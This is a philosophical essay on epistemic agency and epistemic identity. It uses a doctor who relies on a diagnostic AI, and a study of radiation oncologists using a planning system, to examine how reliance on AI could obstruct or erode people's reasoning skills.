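Evaluative control may seem too weak to count as agency. *The activity of reasoning* explains that Hilary Kornblith and Galen Strawson point out that people who reason their way to a conclusion never decide to draw it. A doctor can set her mind to a problem and bring it back when it wanders, but Strawson thinks she then just waits for an answer. Kornblith calls epistemic agency "nothing more than a bit of mythology" (quoted in Kearl 2023, *Epistemic control without voluntarism*). Kearl compares thought, on this view, to digestion, which people influence mainly by avoiding spicy food. Setiya (2013), in *Epistemic agency*, accepts that people believe things for reasons and that their beliefs change, but denies that people are active in any further sense.

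In *On Exercising Epistemic Agency*, Simion argues that if responsibility requires agency, then believing must involve agency, because people are responsible for their beliefs. Sceptics reason in the opposite direction, that people aren't responsible for their beliefs because believing involves no agency. Simion thinks it much more certain that people are responsible, since we criticise each other for bad beliefs, and those we criticise usually defend their beliefs instead of protesting that they had no choice.

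The fact that we criticize people for their beliefs probably isn't enough to show that they are epistemic agents. Levy (2007) concludes that our lack of control over our beliefs typically excuses us. *Epistemic responsibility without epistemic agency* argues instead that people can be responsible for their beliefs, in the sense that norms apply to them, without being epistemic agents. And when we blame a doctor for wrongly believing that a patient has a clot, we may be blaming her for not opening the patient's notes. Opening them is an ordinary action, which Kornblith and Strawson can accept.

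Hieronymi (2008), in *Responsibility for Believing*, has a better reply because she explains what is special about belief. If someone asks the doctor why she is tall, she can only give a cause, but asking why she believes that the patient has a clot is asking for her reasons, and the question is fair even if she has none. The doctor is answerable for the belief because it is her settled view of the matter, whether or not she chose it. Simion makes a compatible point about the claim that belief is a state and not an action. Sitting in a chair is also a state, but it involves a person's agency in a way that being tall does not.

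Kearl's example shows what control without choice could be. Tia draws 99 balls from an urn of 100, sees that they are all black, and becomes confident that the last one is black too. Ham draws the same 99 balls but becomes confident only because a hammer hits his head at the right angle. Neither chose to be confident, but Tia's confidence comes from her belief that if the first 99 balls are black, the last will be as well, and that belief depends on what she has seen.

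A doctor who follows the AI also has a conditional belief, that if the screen shows "clot", the patient has a clot. So on Kearl's view, she isn't like Ham. Her control over what she believes about her patients will depend largely on whether she would give up that conditional belief if the AI began to make mistakes.

*The activity of reasoning* answers Kornblith and Strawson by looking at reasoning as a whole. A person who walks around a room to stretch her legs is acting with an aim, even if she never consciously chose it. Someone who reasons to find out whether a patient has a clot also has an aim of her own, and each inference is part of pursuing it. This seems to describe a doctor working through a hard case well, but it is less helpful for understanding one who glances at a label and believes it, because she may not have reasoned at all.

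If the sceptics are right, the worry about AI remains, but in a different form. The doctor could still stop opening the notes or ordering tests. She could also stop working on her own habits of thought, which is where *A Case for Epistemic Agency* locates people's agency over their beliefs.

### Responding to reasons

Conor McHugh, Hieronymi and Jennifer Lackey all understand epistemic agency in terms of responsiveness to epistemic reasons, meaning reasons that bear on what is true. This explains why agency comes in degrees. A thermometer can't respond to such reasons, a three-year-old can to some extent, and most adults can to a greater extent.

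Lackey adds an account of when people exercise their agency. They do so in what they say when it responds to reasons or evidence. Her book *Criminal Epistemic Injustice* (2023), which Simion discusses at length, concerns false confessions, and it describes three ways in which police can undermine a suspect's agency:

- They bypass it when they keep a suspect awake, hungry and alone until he confesses. None of this gives him a reason to think that he is guilty.
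- They exploit it when they lie to a suspect who trusts them. He reasons well from false premises and concludes that he committed a crime he can't remember.
- They subvert it when they threaten him with execution, so that confessing is the only real option he has left. Lackey compares this to handing over money at gunpoint.

Milder versions of all three could occur in a hospital. A doctor at the end of a double shift may approve whatever is on the screen. A rested doctor may believe an AI's fluent but false explanation. And if the hospital punishes doctors who overrule the AI, a doctor may write "clot" while believing something else. She would still control what she believes, but not what she says.

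Simion objects that Lackey's account doesn't distinguish people who can't exercise their epistemic agency from people who exercise it badly. In her example, a sexist named George believes a male colleague who is a notorious liar on the topic over a female expert who tells him the opposite. His belief doesn't respond to the evidence, so on Lackey's account it isn't an exercise of his epistemic agency, and neither is a confession that police extract by torture. Yet George's failure is his own in a way that the suspect's is not. Similarly, a driver who sees a drowning child and carries on to a party ignores a moral reason, but he is still exercising his moral agency, though terribly.

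One could try to repair the account by asking how a person's way of thinking would work in other situations, as John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza do for moral responsibility. On their view, an action expresses someone's agency if it comes from a process of their own through which they regularly recognise reasons and would act on them in at least some situations. An ordinary liar passes this test, since he knows the truth and would tell it if he had enough to gain. But Simion points out that someone with a strong enough disposition to lie would fail it, so a liar could escape responsibility by becoming more disposed to lie.

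Her own proposal, Exercise Minimalism, has two conditions. Epistemic norms must apply to what the person does, and nothing must obstruct the person's capacity to respond to the reasons those norms generate, even if the person doesn't respond to them.

Simion explains obstruction with a scheme from the philosopher Ernest Sosa. The seat of a capacity is the part of a person's make-up that gives her the capacity. Her shape is her present condition, such as being drunk or exhausted. Her situation is where she is, such as inside a locked car. Bad shape or a bad situation can stop her from using a capacity she still has. If she caused the obstruction, she is still to blame, like someone who sees a drowning child and locks herself in the car.

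On this view, a suspect who confesses under torture isn't exercising his epistemic agency, because his psychological state prevents it. A suspect whom the police deceive is exercising his, but on false evidence. The same would be true of the doctor who reads and weighs a misleading explanation from the AI. She hasn't lost any agency, though she may end up with a false belief and have good grounds for a complaint against the manufacturer.

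Simion's treatment of George is less convincing. She introduces him as someone whose failure is his own, but later holds that his bias blocks his capacity, so his belief isn't an exercise of it. On her account, he is to blame only because he acquired the bias through his own agency. This is Lackey's verdict with an explanation of the blame added. Simion also doesn't say how strong a habit must be to count as an obstruction, so it is unclear whether the doctor's habit, after three years of approving diagnoses, is mere carelessness, like the driver's, or an obstruction, like George's bias.

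### Judging reliably and answering to others

Sosa's own account of judgment requires more than responsiveness. A quiz-show contestant who guesses is trying to give the right answer, but Sosa doesn't count the guess as a judgment. To judge, in his sense, is to affirm something while trying to get it right reliably enough, and not by luck. A person who judges therefore needs some sense of how reliable she is on the question, and should hold back when she isn't reliable enough. *Acting in Order to Know, Knowing in Order to Act* (Navarro, 2016) reports that for Sosa, a person who asks herself whether she knows something should consider how reliable her belief is.

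Philosophers test this idea by imagining a clairvoyant who doesn't know she is one. Her hunches are reliably right, but as far as she can tell they are only hunches. Sosa thinks her beliefs lack a higher kind of value, although *Can Performance Epistemology Explain Higher Epistemic Value?* argues that his theory fails to explain why. A doctor whose AI is right in 95 cases out of 100, but who has never wondered about its record, is in much the same position.

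Sosa's standard may be too high for a definition of agency. Kearl objects that awareness of one's own reliability is an ideal for epistemic agents, and that someone can fall short of it and still be an agent. The standard also assumes that judging is something people do with an aim, which *A Limitation on the Agency Involved in Judgment* questions.

Catherine Elgin starts from the fact that nobody can check everything alone. Her central principle, as Larson describes it in *Responsibility to Reflect*, is that people should reason only with beliefs and principles that they could advocate and endorse in a community of epistemic equals. Larson gives the example of Theodore, who believes that dogs can grow to over 20 feet tall because he read a book about Clifford the Big Red Dog. His friends ask how he came to believe this, then explain that he shouldn't get his facts from that kind of book.

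For Elgin, an agent is the author of her commitments. An agent chooses when to stop gathering evidence and can defend stopping there. Someone who has absorbed a belief from her surroundings and can't say why it is reasonable isn't its author, and holds it "heteronomously". According to New Books Network's introduction to her book *Epistemic Ecology* (2025), Elgin also distinguishes belief from acceptance, an active attitude that involves reflection and assessment. This distinction avoids much of the puzzle about whether people can believe at will, because they can plainly choose to reflect on a claim and assess it.

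On this account, depending on others is part of agency. Members of a community use its standards to correct themselves, and they also contribute to those standards. They have to support their claims with reasons that could convince their peers, so popularity isn't enough. Ambardekar lends this approach some support in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, arguing that Kornblith's case against the value of reflection applies only to people who reflect alone.

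### The doctor approves a diagnosis

Late in a shift, the AI names a clot as the most likely diagnosis for the breathless woman and gives its reasons in a paragraph underneath. The doctor doesn't read the paragraph or look at the test results. She has never asked how often the AI is right, and if the screen had shown "pneumonia" she would have believed that instead. She approves the diagnosis and tells the family that it is a clot. (A doctor can also approve a diagnosis without believing it, just to get the treatment started. This one believes it.)

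If she had gone through the AI's diagnoses for 200 patients on her ward last month and found that 190 were right, she would have a reason to trust the AI, even without reading the paragraph.

Or suppose she couldn't check even if she tried. The system shows a diagnosis without an explanation, the manufacturer publishes no figures, and she can't open the test results until she has approved something.

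The table shows whether she exercises her epistemic agency in each case.

| Account, and what it requires | She has checked nothing | She has checked the AI's record | She couldn't check if she tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lackey: her belief responds to evidence | Hardly, since she would have believed any diagnosis on the screen | Yes, to evidence about the AI | Hardly |
| Hieronymi: she has settled a question and can be asked for her reasons | Yes, though her reasons are poor | Yes | Yes, though her reasons are poor |
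| Sosa: she is trying to be reliably right | No | Yes | No, she can only hope to be right |
| Elgin: she could defend the belief to her peers | No | Yes, if they accept the record as a reason | Only if someone else has checked and she knows it |
| Simion: nothing obstructs her capacity to respond to reasons | Yes, but she exercises it badly | Yes | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because it depends on which norm applies. If the norm is to believe what the patient's test results support, her capacity is blocked, because the system is hiding those results from her. If the norm is not to believe without good grounds, she could follow it by noticing that she has no good reason to trust the screen and suspending judgment. She doesn't, so on Simion's account she is exercising her agency badly, just as she was when she had checked nothing.

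Fischer and Ravizza's test is even harder to apply, because the result depends on which process produced the belief. If it was her habit of believing what is on the screen, that habit lets her recognise few reasons. If the process includes the AI, it responds to test results very well, perhaps better than the doctor ever did. Fischer and Ravizza also require the process to be the person's own. Simion sets this condition aside because her examples don't depend on it, but it may matter most when AI is involved.

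An examiner doesn't have to pick a single winner. Meek (2026), in *Defining Epistemic Agency*, ran focus groups with epistemologists and educational psychologists, and concluded that education needs a model covering both how people in fact exercise their agency, including badly, and how they ought to. Simion's account suits the question of blame. It is much less useful for detecting a decline, because a doctor who approves a thousand diagnoses unread has exercised her agency a thousand times. Sosa's and Elgin's standards are more informative here. If she used to ask about a source's record before trusting it and no longer does, or used to be able to defend her diagnoses and no longer can, then something has changed. (Whether she would be right to defer to a more accurate source is a separate question.)

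Elgin's standard also has a weakness, because the AI can supply the defence along with the diagnosis. A doctor could read that defence aloud to her colleagues and sound as though she had thought the case through. To find out whether she had, they would have to ask something it doesn't cover, such as what would have changed her mind.

### Erosion or obstruction

Claire, the woman trying to give up the racist beliefs she grew up with, comes from an example by the philosopher Patrick Bondy that didn't involve technology. Coeckelbergh adds AI to the example and describes three ways it could hold her back. Someone with an interest in maintaining racism could use AI to profile her and target her with propaganda. Search engines and social media could show her mostly people who share her old beliefs, without anyone intending it. AI could also show her so many statistics that she notices a correlation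 between skin colour and success in her society and takes it as support for racism, even though correlation doesn't show causation.

She could still change her mind, but as Coeckelbergh points out, that would take more effort than keeping the belief. He compares her to shoppers in a supermarket that displays organic food prominently, who can buy anything but tend to buy what they see first. A diagnostic system could influence a doctor in the same way if approving its suggestion took one click and overruling it required a written explanation.

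This is a thought experiment, so it shows how AI could make it harder to revise a belief, but not how often this happens. Coeckelbergh acknowledges that the internet can also help by making information more widely available. Claire might well use it to find the science she needs.

Coeckelbergh writes of diminished agency, but in his account Claire is mostly obstructed from exercising the agency she has. In Simion's terms, she is in a bad situation. Coeckelbergh adds that she struggles partly because she never learned to question such beliefs where she grew up, which makes her more like the student who never forms a skill than the doctor who loses one. Neither problem is erosion, so her case doesn't show that AI wears away a capacity people already have.

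To find out whether someone's agency has eroded, an examiner would have to change that person's surroundings. If Claire left social media for a few months and then weighed the evidence about race as well as anyone, her surroundings had been obstructing her. If she had once been good at revising her beliefs and was now bad at it wherever she went, her agency would have eroded.

The same test would work for a doctor who follows the AI's suggestion even after she has noticed a good reason against it. Suppose she spends a month at a clinic without the system. If she acts on such reasons again from the first day, the system had been stopping her. But she might start to follow the referral letter, or a senior colleague's first remark, as she used to follow the AI. To test her agency, the examiner therefore has to take the AI away and also give her another source that she has reason to doubt.

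An obstruction that lasts long enough could become a habit of this kind. The philosopher Michael Lynch argues that easy searching makes people lazy about the kinds of knowledge that require reasoning, and Coeckelbergh, drawing on Lynch, suggests that AI may encourage the same "epistemic laziness". Neither Claire's story nor the philosophy of agency can confirm this prediction about what happens to people over time.

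Simion would probably call even a fixed habit an obstruction, since she treats George's ingrained bias as a matter of bad shape. She locates the capacity itself in a person's cognitive architecture, which a few years of using software are unlikely to damage. If only such damage counted as erosion, AI would almost never erode anyone's agency. But a doctor who no longer acts on good reasons to doubt a source, even when she is well rested, and whichever hospital she is in, can do less across a range of conditions than she once could. For anyone assessing her, that is a lasting decline in capacity, even if her cognitive architecture is intact.

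## Describing a person's epistemic identity

A doctor who relies on AI could keep her diagnostic skill and go on governing her own beliefs, yet come to see herself as a different kind of knower. Finding out whether this has happened requires comparing her epistemic identity before and after she began relying on AI, but writers use the term "epistemic identity" in several senses. Osbeck and Nersessian introduced it in *Epistemic Identities in Interdisciplinary Science* (2017) to help explain how scientists from different fields work together, though they admitted that "identity" is "hopelessly vague". In 2025, Centa Strahovnik and Strahovnik still found the concept underdeveloped and little used.

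### What belongs to an epistemic identity

Centa Strahovnik and Strahovnik define epistemic identity as a person's beliefs about knowing, habits and abilities, and values. This definition is convenient for an examiner because a change could show up in any of the three parts. Beliefs about knowing include the beliefs that nobody can know something without feeling certain of it and that the senses sometimes mislead. They also include beliefs that strongly affect how someone judges, such as "I always go with my gut feelings" about other people's motives. Habits and abilities include virtues such as curiosity, intellectual humility and open-mindedness, and values include a person's standards for when the evidence is good enough.

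In *Bounded Reflectivism and Epistemic Identity* (2022), the philosopher Nick Byrd uses the term more broadly. He says a person has an epistemic identity when she treats certain beliefs, which can be about anything, as part of who she is. He imagines someone who miscalculates a tip, sees a friend's surprise, redoes the sum and corrects it. When the friend then mentions a scandal in that person's political party, the person uses the same careful thinking to make excuses. Byrd cites an experiment in which more reflective people were better at interpreting invented studies on neutral topics. When the studies concerned gun control, people on both sides tended to misread evidence against their own views, and the more reflective people were more biased in this way.

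Suppose the doctor belongs to an association that campaigns against AI diagnosis, and she finds fault with every study that favours it. Byrd would count her opposition to AI as part of her epistemic identity. Centa Strahovnik and Strahovnik would count only the way she treats the studies, because for them epistemic identity is more about how people know than about what they believe. Their narrower use suits an examiner better, because on Byrd's, a doctor who left the association and dropped its cause would have a new epistemic identity even if she weighed evidence exactly as before. Byrd's account is still a useful warning that people may defend their beliefs about AI the way they defend a political party.

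Education researchers use the term in a third way, which descends from the psychologist William Perry. Hofer (2001), in *Personal Epistemology Research*, reports that Perry's team interviewed Harvard students every year in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Perry expected their answers to reflect differences in personality, but found that students tended to change in the same direction. Many began as dualists, who think every question has a right answer, which the teacher should supply. Then they noticed that people disagree, and for a while they treated conflicting opinions as equally good. Later they saw that some views are better than others, and finally they learned to commit to a view while accepting that knowledge is uncertain. Hofer adds that fewer adults reach this last outlook than one might hope, so an examiner shouldn't assume that the doctor had it before she used AI.

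*Epistemic Identity and Undergraduate Students' Understandings of Psychology* (Caltabiano, Adam and Denham, 2019) uses "epistemic identity" to mean a student's position on a scale of this kind. The researchers asked 104 psychology students in four year groups about 20 pairs of opposed ideas, such as whether psychology concerns individuals or social life. They classed students who embraced one side and rejected the other as absolutist, and those who weighed both sides according to the context as evaluative. Two positions in between were for students who relied on personal experience or on rules. Students in later years tended to hold more sophisticated positions. But these were different students surveyed at one time, so we can't tell from the study whether any of them changed or whether, perhaps, the absolutists had dropped out.

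Unlike the three-part definition, Perry's scheme can also be used to judge which changes are improvements. If the doctor used to weigh conflicting opinions about a patient but now waits for the AI to give the right answer, she has moved back towards dualism, with the AI in the role of teacher.

Researchers dispute whether people's outlooks move through stages like this. Hofer describes the psychologist Marlene Schommer's rival view that a person's beliefs about knowledge are more or less independent of each other. On this view, someone might think both that knowledge is always tentative and that people learn a thing quickly or not at all. Forty years into this research, Sandoval (2012) wrote that none of its models adequately explained the evidence. Adam and Vandecandelaere (2026) found that beliefs about knowledge differ from topic to topic even within psychology, depending on features such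 as how biologically certain a topic seems. A doctor might likewise think that a blood test settles whether a patient has had a heart attack, but that chronic pain always calls for interpretation. An examiner should therefore describe the doctor's epistemic identity for particular kinds of case, since a single label could hide a change in some of them.

Osbeck and Nersessian also consider the part other people play in identity. They studied bioengineering laboratories, where biologists and engineers often disagreed about what good science is. In their account, people enact identity in their work, and it includes a sense of belonging to a group, a perspective on the data, values and feelings. One researcher said that, "as a biochemist", they knew that some of the strains the modellers wanted wouldn't grow. A doctor also learns from her profession what counts as a good reason, and how colleagues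 and managers see her may affect how she sees herself.

### What she says and what she does

The epistemic identity a person claims can differ from their actual one. For example, a teacher may wrongly think he is a fair and unbiased grader. Centa Strahovnik and Strahovnik call the claimed identity "self-ascribed" and note that both identities can affect what a person does. If the teacher is sure he is fair, he has little reason to hide the names on the essays he grades. Similarly, a doctor who believes she still works out every case herself has little reason to practise.

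She could also underrate herself. After a year of approving mostly correct suggestions, she might call herself a button-pusher, although she still overrules the AI whenever it is wrong.

Questionnaires may not reveal a person's actual epistemic identity. *What Students Say Versus What They Do Regarding Scientific Inquiry* describes a course in which future primary-school teachers pursued their own scientific questions. Their answers to two established questionnaires about the nature of science barely changed, and they kept repeating what seemed to be memorised definitions. Similarly, a doctor might say she treats the AI "as a second opinion" because her hospital's training course taught her the phrase.

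Watching what she does is better, but it can also mislead. If she has stopped asking why her patients fell ill, she may no longer care, or she may have only nine minutes with each one. To tell which, the examiner needs to see her on a day when she has time.

The table describes the doctor under each part of the definition.

| Part of her identity | Three years ago | After a change | How an examiner could tell |
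|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about knowing | She thought that nobody knew the diagnosis until someone could explain how it produced the symptoms | She thinks that a reliable system's answer is enough | Ask what would entitle a colleague to say "we know it's a clot", then see what she accepts on the ward |
| Practices and dispositions | She looked for the finding that didn't fit | She stops looking once the AI's label seems plausible | Watch her on an unhurried case in which one finding doesn't fit |
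| Values | An unexplained recovery bothered her | She is content if the patient goes home | See whether she follows up a puzzling case when nobody requires it |

Only the second change is clearly for the worse. A doctor who has checked the AI's record may be right to accept its answer without an explanation, so her new belief about knowing could be an improvement. The change in her values is harder to judge. Her patients might not mind, as long as she still notices when something is wrong, but she may be less likely to notice if she doesn't care why they recover.

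She could also change in one part and not in another. For example, she might keep her values but lose the habits that serve them, sincerely telling students that understanding matters most when she hasn't looked up an unfamiliar disease in months.

### A year in radiation oncology

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) follows a group of cancer specialists at a hospital with five sites in North America through their first year of routinely using an AI system. Radiation oncologists try to destroy a tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. The system, which the researchers call RadPlan, drafts a plan of the radiation doses, and the staff review and adjust it.

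The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 7 dosimetrists (who draw up the treatment plans) and 8 administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews and 5 workshops over the year, and sat in on 52 sessions in which clinicians thought aloud as they worked.

By the hospital's measures, RadPlan was a success. Planning was about 15% faster, the plans were slightly better, and staff said they felt more confident. But within a few months some clinicians were uneasy. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense at once when something was off in a complex plan, but now this happened less often. A physicist said that the AI's suggestions had all started to look right to him, even when they weren't perfect.

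The researchers also found that one dosimetrist, who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand, often stopped at one or two after seeing RadPlan's version. Experienced staff remained wary of RadPlan in difficult cases, and one senior oncologist ignored its plan for a patient with unusual anatomy. Less experienced staff sometimes trusted RadPlan even in such cases.

By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. Early on, people had called RadPlan a "teammate" or an "assistant". Later they worried about becoming "AI babysitters", "button-pushers" and "bystanders in their own practice". They mostly expected to keep their jobs but find them less meaningful. One physicist thought managers might come to see clinicians as "just expensive supervisors for the AI", though the hospital took no step in that direction during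 the study.

A few resisted. One participant made at least one plan a week without RadPlan. Another ran a weekly bet in which team members guessed what RadPlan would produce before they ran it, and the closest guess won a coffee.

Of the three parts of the definition, the evidence of change is most direct for practices, because the researchers observed some of it. The clinicians' values seem to have changed least, as they were upset because they still cared about their craft. Interviews like these could miss the change in values that the table describes, because a doctor who has stopped caring about the craft and is content with a correct label may report that everything is fine.

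Around the third month, the researchers and clinicians began designing an addition to RadPlan's screen called Social Transparency. It displayed notes on who had changed a plan, what they changed, when, and why. Only clinicians could see the notes, they could hide their names, and the researchers kept the notes separate from performance data. The notes recorded information that RadPlan could not access, such as visa restrictions that affected how to treat a patient from abroad.

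Clinicians said the notes helped them resist following RadPlan blindly and sharpened their manual skills. Seeing colleagues overrule it made some notice how quickly they had been approving its plans. One physicist enjoyed watching his peers fix its mistakes because it reassured him that he was still needed. An oncologist said that in one month the team had caught 23 breaches of dose limits that RadPlan had missed. The team used its notes to prevent a staff cut.

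The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this the notes caused. Clinicians were using them by about the middle of the year, but the dosimetrists still reported slower manual planning by the ninth month. The notes may have improved how the clinicians saw themselves more than what they could do alone.

### What the clinicians' reports can establish

The interviews are good evidence that some of these clinicians came to see themselves differently, because people can usually report how they see themselves. The researchers also spoke to staff at several points in the year, so they didn't have to rely entirely on people's memories of how they used to feel. However, RadPlan had already been in use for a month or more when the first interviews took place. Ehsan and colleagues also mostly attribute these views to "some" or "several" participants, so it is unclear how common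 the views were.

The same reports are weak evidence that anyone lost skill. The senior oncologist's alarm may have gone off less often because RadPlan's drafts had fewer faults. A dosimetrist who feels slow may be comparing herself with the software. In a workshop, Ehsan and colleagues asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan from scratch, and they report that it took them longer than it used to. One participant said they had "unlearned some optimizations I used to know by heart". But the researchers describe the exercise as informal and give no earlier timings for comparison. Their phrase "demonstrable deskilling" is too strong for this evidence. Demonstrating a loss would have required measuring unaided planning before and after RadPlan was introduced.

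The participants' accounts may also have been biased. Interviewers asked them how sharp their intuition felt, which invites people to look for a decline. Some feared staff cuts, and evidence that RadPlan needed skilled supervision helped protect their jobs. In a later workshop, a dosimetrist said that each documented disagreement with the AI was part of "a case file for my own necessity". The participants may still have been sincere, since Byrd's account suggests that people can reason carefully and in good faith towards conclusions that protect their sense of who they are. Pride could instead lead an expert to deny that she has lost anything, so an examiner can't correct for the bias simply by assuming that people exaggerate.

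Distress doesn't show a loss of skill either. Centa Strahovnik and Strahovnik discuss the sociologist Loren Demerath, who thinks people maintain identities partly because their identities make them feel they understand the world and their place in it. On that view, losing an identity can be disorienting in itself. A radiation oncologist might feel lost because her role has changed, even if she can still plan a treatment by hand as well as before.

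Self-reports are most useful for helping an examiner decide what to test. Ehsan and colleagues worked with the clinicians on questions for staff to ask themselves, including which parts of their work give it meaning and which skills might fade. If a dosimetrist answers that she no longer trusts her ability to spot a bad plan, the examiner can test that skill first.

### Whether the new identity could be better

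Some changes in a person's epistemic identity are desirable, and education is supposed to bring some of them about. Perry's students, for example, gave up their belief that the teacher had all the answers. A doctor might likewise be better off if she stopped seeing herself as someone who never needs help. Suppose she compares three years of her first diagnoses with what the patients turned out to have, and learns that she often misses rare diseases that the AI catches. She starts asking for help with those cases and keeps trusting herself with the rest. The identity she claims is now closer to her actual one, and she is more humble in the sense that Centa Strahovnik and Strahovnik favour, because her confidence fits her abilities. They warn, though, that humility towards a system that outperforms people can turn into deference.

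They also propose that people think of AI chatbots as epistemic partners instead of tools. A calculator is a tool because its user knows roughly how it works, controls it, and decides what to do with the result. An epistemic partner is opaque to its user, runs on its own internal logic, produces new material, and can replace a person's thinking as well as assist it. *Generative AI User Experience* (2026) applies a similar idea to education, where students, teachers and AI would build knowledge together under rules about authorship and accountability. A doctor who thought this way might see herself as a member of a team and take pride in what the team finds.

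An AI can't take its share of the responsibility as a human partner can. If the diagnosis is wrong, the doctor has to explain it to the family. Centa Strahovnik and Strahovnik accept that AI systems lack the understanding and responsibility of a human partner. They say they mean "partner" loosely, as in "sparring partner", and suggest "quasi-partnership" as an alternative.

Their way of telling partners from tools is more problematic. They call the same system a tool when someone critically evaluates the ideas it generates, and a partner when someone accepts its output without contributing much. By this definition, the doctor who approves "clot" without reading the explanation has an epistemic partner, while a colleague who argues with every suggestion has only a tool. Most people would expect a good partnership to look more like the second case.

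A search engine returns competing sources, and the user has to compare them and decide which to believe, whereas a chatbot returns a single fluent answer. *Position* (2026) warns that a user who treats the chatbot as an oracle hands over the work of deciding whom to trust, which it calls a transfer of epistemic agency.

An examiner should therefore be neither reassured nor alarmed when a doctor calls the AI her partner. The radiation oncology staff called RadPlan a teammate in the early months, when they were already starting to take shortcuts. The examiner would learn more by going through the doctor's last ten diagnoses with her and asking what she contributed to each.

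## Tracing how reliance on AI could weaken these capacities

Suppose an examiner reviews the doctor's last ten diagnoses with her and finds that she contributed almost nothing to any of them. She may be out of practice, or the AI's answers may give her no reason to be suspicious. She may have become as confident in the answers as the AI sounds, no longer find out when she is wrong, or no longer care. Her hospital may also leave her no choice. These causes affect different capacities at different speeds, and an examiner can look for evidence against each.

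### Lost practice

The oldest explanation is that people lose skills they don't use. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, applied it to industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automated everything they could and left human operators to watch the machinery and take over when it failed. But an operator who only watches gets no practice at taking over. Bainbridge argued that a former expert who has spent years watching may handle the plant like a beginner. Experienced operators make few movements when they adjust a plant by hand, and the output changes smoothly, while beginners overcorrect and make the output swing above and below its target. The former expert will also have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job takes more skill than usual.

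She thought that knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators can devise a strategy for an unfamiliar fault only if they understand the plant, and they gain that understanding by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge therefore worried about the next generation of operators. The people watching the first automated plants had once run them by hand, and the new systems were "riding on their skills". In the hospital, the doctor with fifteen years' experience is like those first operators, and her students are like their successors. Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the problems remained.

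Bainbridge's operators had little say in what the machines took over, whereas the doctor may hand a task to the AI simply to save effort. This cognitive offloading is often harmless. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) explains that offloading can improve immediate results but may reduce learning when the aid replaces the reasoning, memory or problem-solving that builds a skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) points out that AI can take over this work in nearly every kind of reasoning.

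*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) turns the idea into a rule for a simulation. Each task closes part of the gap between a person's current skill and full mastery, but a task done with AI closes much less of it. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a case worked alone closes 5% of the remaining gap and a case worked with AI closes 0.5%, a student who started from nothing would be 92% of the way to mastery after 50 cases alone, but only 22% after 50 cases with AI. The rule assumes that people learn less when they use AI, so the simulation can't be evidence that they do.

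Ferdman (2025) argues in *AI deskilling is a structural problem* that having a skill means controlling an activity, which includes starting it oneself and adjusting it as it unfolds, whereas a habit is only a response to something in the surroundings. Instruction usually can't give people this control. They gain it slowly through practice, by making attempts and mistakes and facing disappointments, usually with a mentor. A doctor who begins a case by asking herself what could be wrong is exercising a skill. If she starts to think only when a list appears on the screen, she has something closer to a habit, even if she handles the list well.

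Ferdman calls surroundings "capacity-hostile" when they offer people few occasions to use a capacity and discourage them from finding other occasions. She accepts that some automation is harmless. A washing machine frees people from drudgery, and someone who lets an AI plan her day may use the same abilities elsewhere. But she worries that AI now takes over writing, searching, planning and deciding all at once, which leaves people fewer other activities that could make up for the loss.

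Access to AI alone may not cause a decline. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners who had used an AI assistant did not do significantly worse on a later test without it than learners who had never had it. The assistant gave complete solutions only on request, and learners who requested them tended to do worse afterwards, though this may be because weaker learners requested more of them. *Position* notes that older aids such as writing often led people to reorganise their mental work without any overall decline, but argues that generative AI is different because it can weigh evidence and compare alternatives for people.

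Lost practice should mainly affect judgment, especially the steps that the AI takes over, such as listing possible diagnoses. An experienced doctor's judgment would probably take months or years to decline, while a student could start to fall behind in the first week. If the doctor's skill at examining patients, which she still does every day, has declined just as much, lack of practice isn't the explanation. That explanation would also be doubtful if doctors who ask the AI for whole diagnoses kept their unaided skill as well as doctors who use it only to check their own.

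The examiner should also rule out unfamiliarity with the situation, which can look like lost skill. Plant operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Bainbridge pointed out that someone who has to take over suddenly lacks this feel. A doctor may do badly when the AI crashes halfway through a case because they don't know enough about the patient, even if they know as much medicine as ever.

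### Lost cues

A chatbot's single answer gives the doctor less reason for suspicion than a page of conflicting search results. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, argue that such an answer hides the choices behind it, including which views it leaves out. The friendly, conversational format also gives her little hint that she could dispute what she reads. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that references may even make her less careful by giving the impression that the checking is already done. Asking a second chatbot may not help much either. They cite a study in which models of different sizes and from different families all gave one of two answers when asked for a metaphor for time.

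*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) describes how people normally check what others tell them. They consider whether the speaker knows about the topic and means to be honest. They also check the content. To understand a sentence, people call up related beliefs, and they become suspicious if the sentence clashes with them. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. You know that doctors finish their training later than that, so you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil. People can be vigilant and still trust each other. Sperber and colleagues compare this to walking down a crowded street, where people can relax because everyone is keeping half an eye on everyone else.

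The doctor can't easily check the source of a chatbot's answer, because it has no single author whose expertise or motives she could consider. She can still check the content, but only against what she already believes about clots and pneumonia. If she has lost some of that knowledge through lack of practice, fewer wrong answers will seem odd to her.

Vigilance itself seems unlikely to vanish after a few years of using chatbots, because it appears early in childhood and responds to what is at stake. According to Sperber and colleagues, three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been right before. Sperber and colleagues also discuss experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert that seemed to show that people automatically believe what they hear. Participants read statements about the meanings of words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then saw a signal that told them whether each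 statement was true. When the researchers distracted participants during the signal, the participants later tended to remember false statements as true. But the effect disappeared when later researchers used statements whose falsehood would matter to people, such as "Patrick is a good father".

So the lack of cues probably obstructs the doctor's epistemic agency more than it erodes it, and can do so from her first question. But it could have a lasting effect if she forgets where a claim came from, which *Position* notes people also need to remember. If she recalls that a symptom points to a clot but not whether she read this in a textbook or a chatbot's answer, she can't correct the belief when she learns that the chatbot was unreliable.

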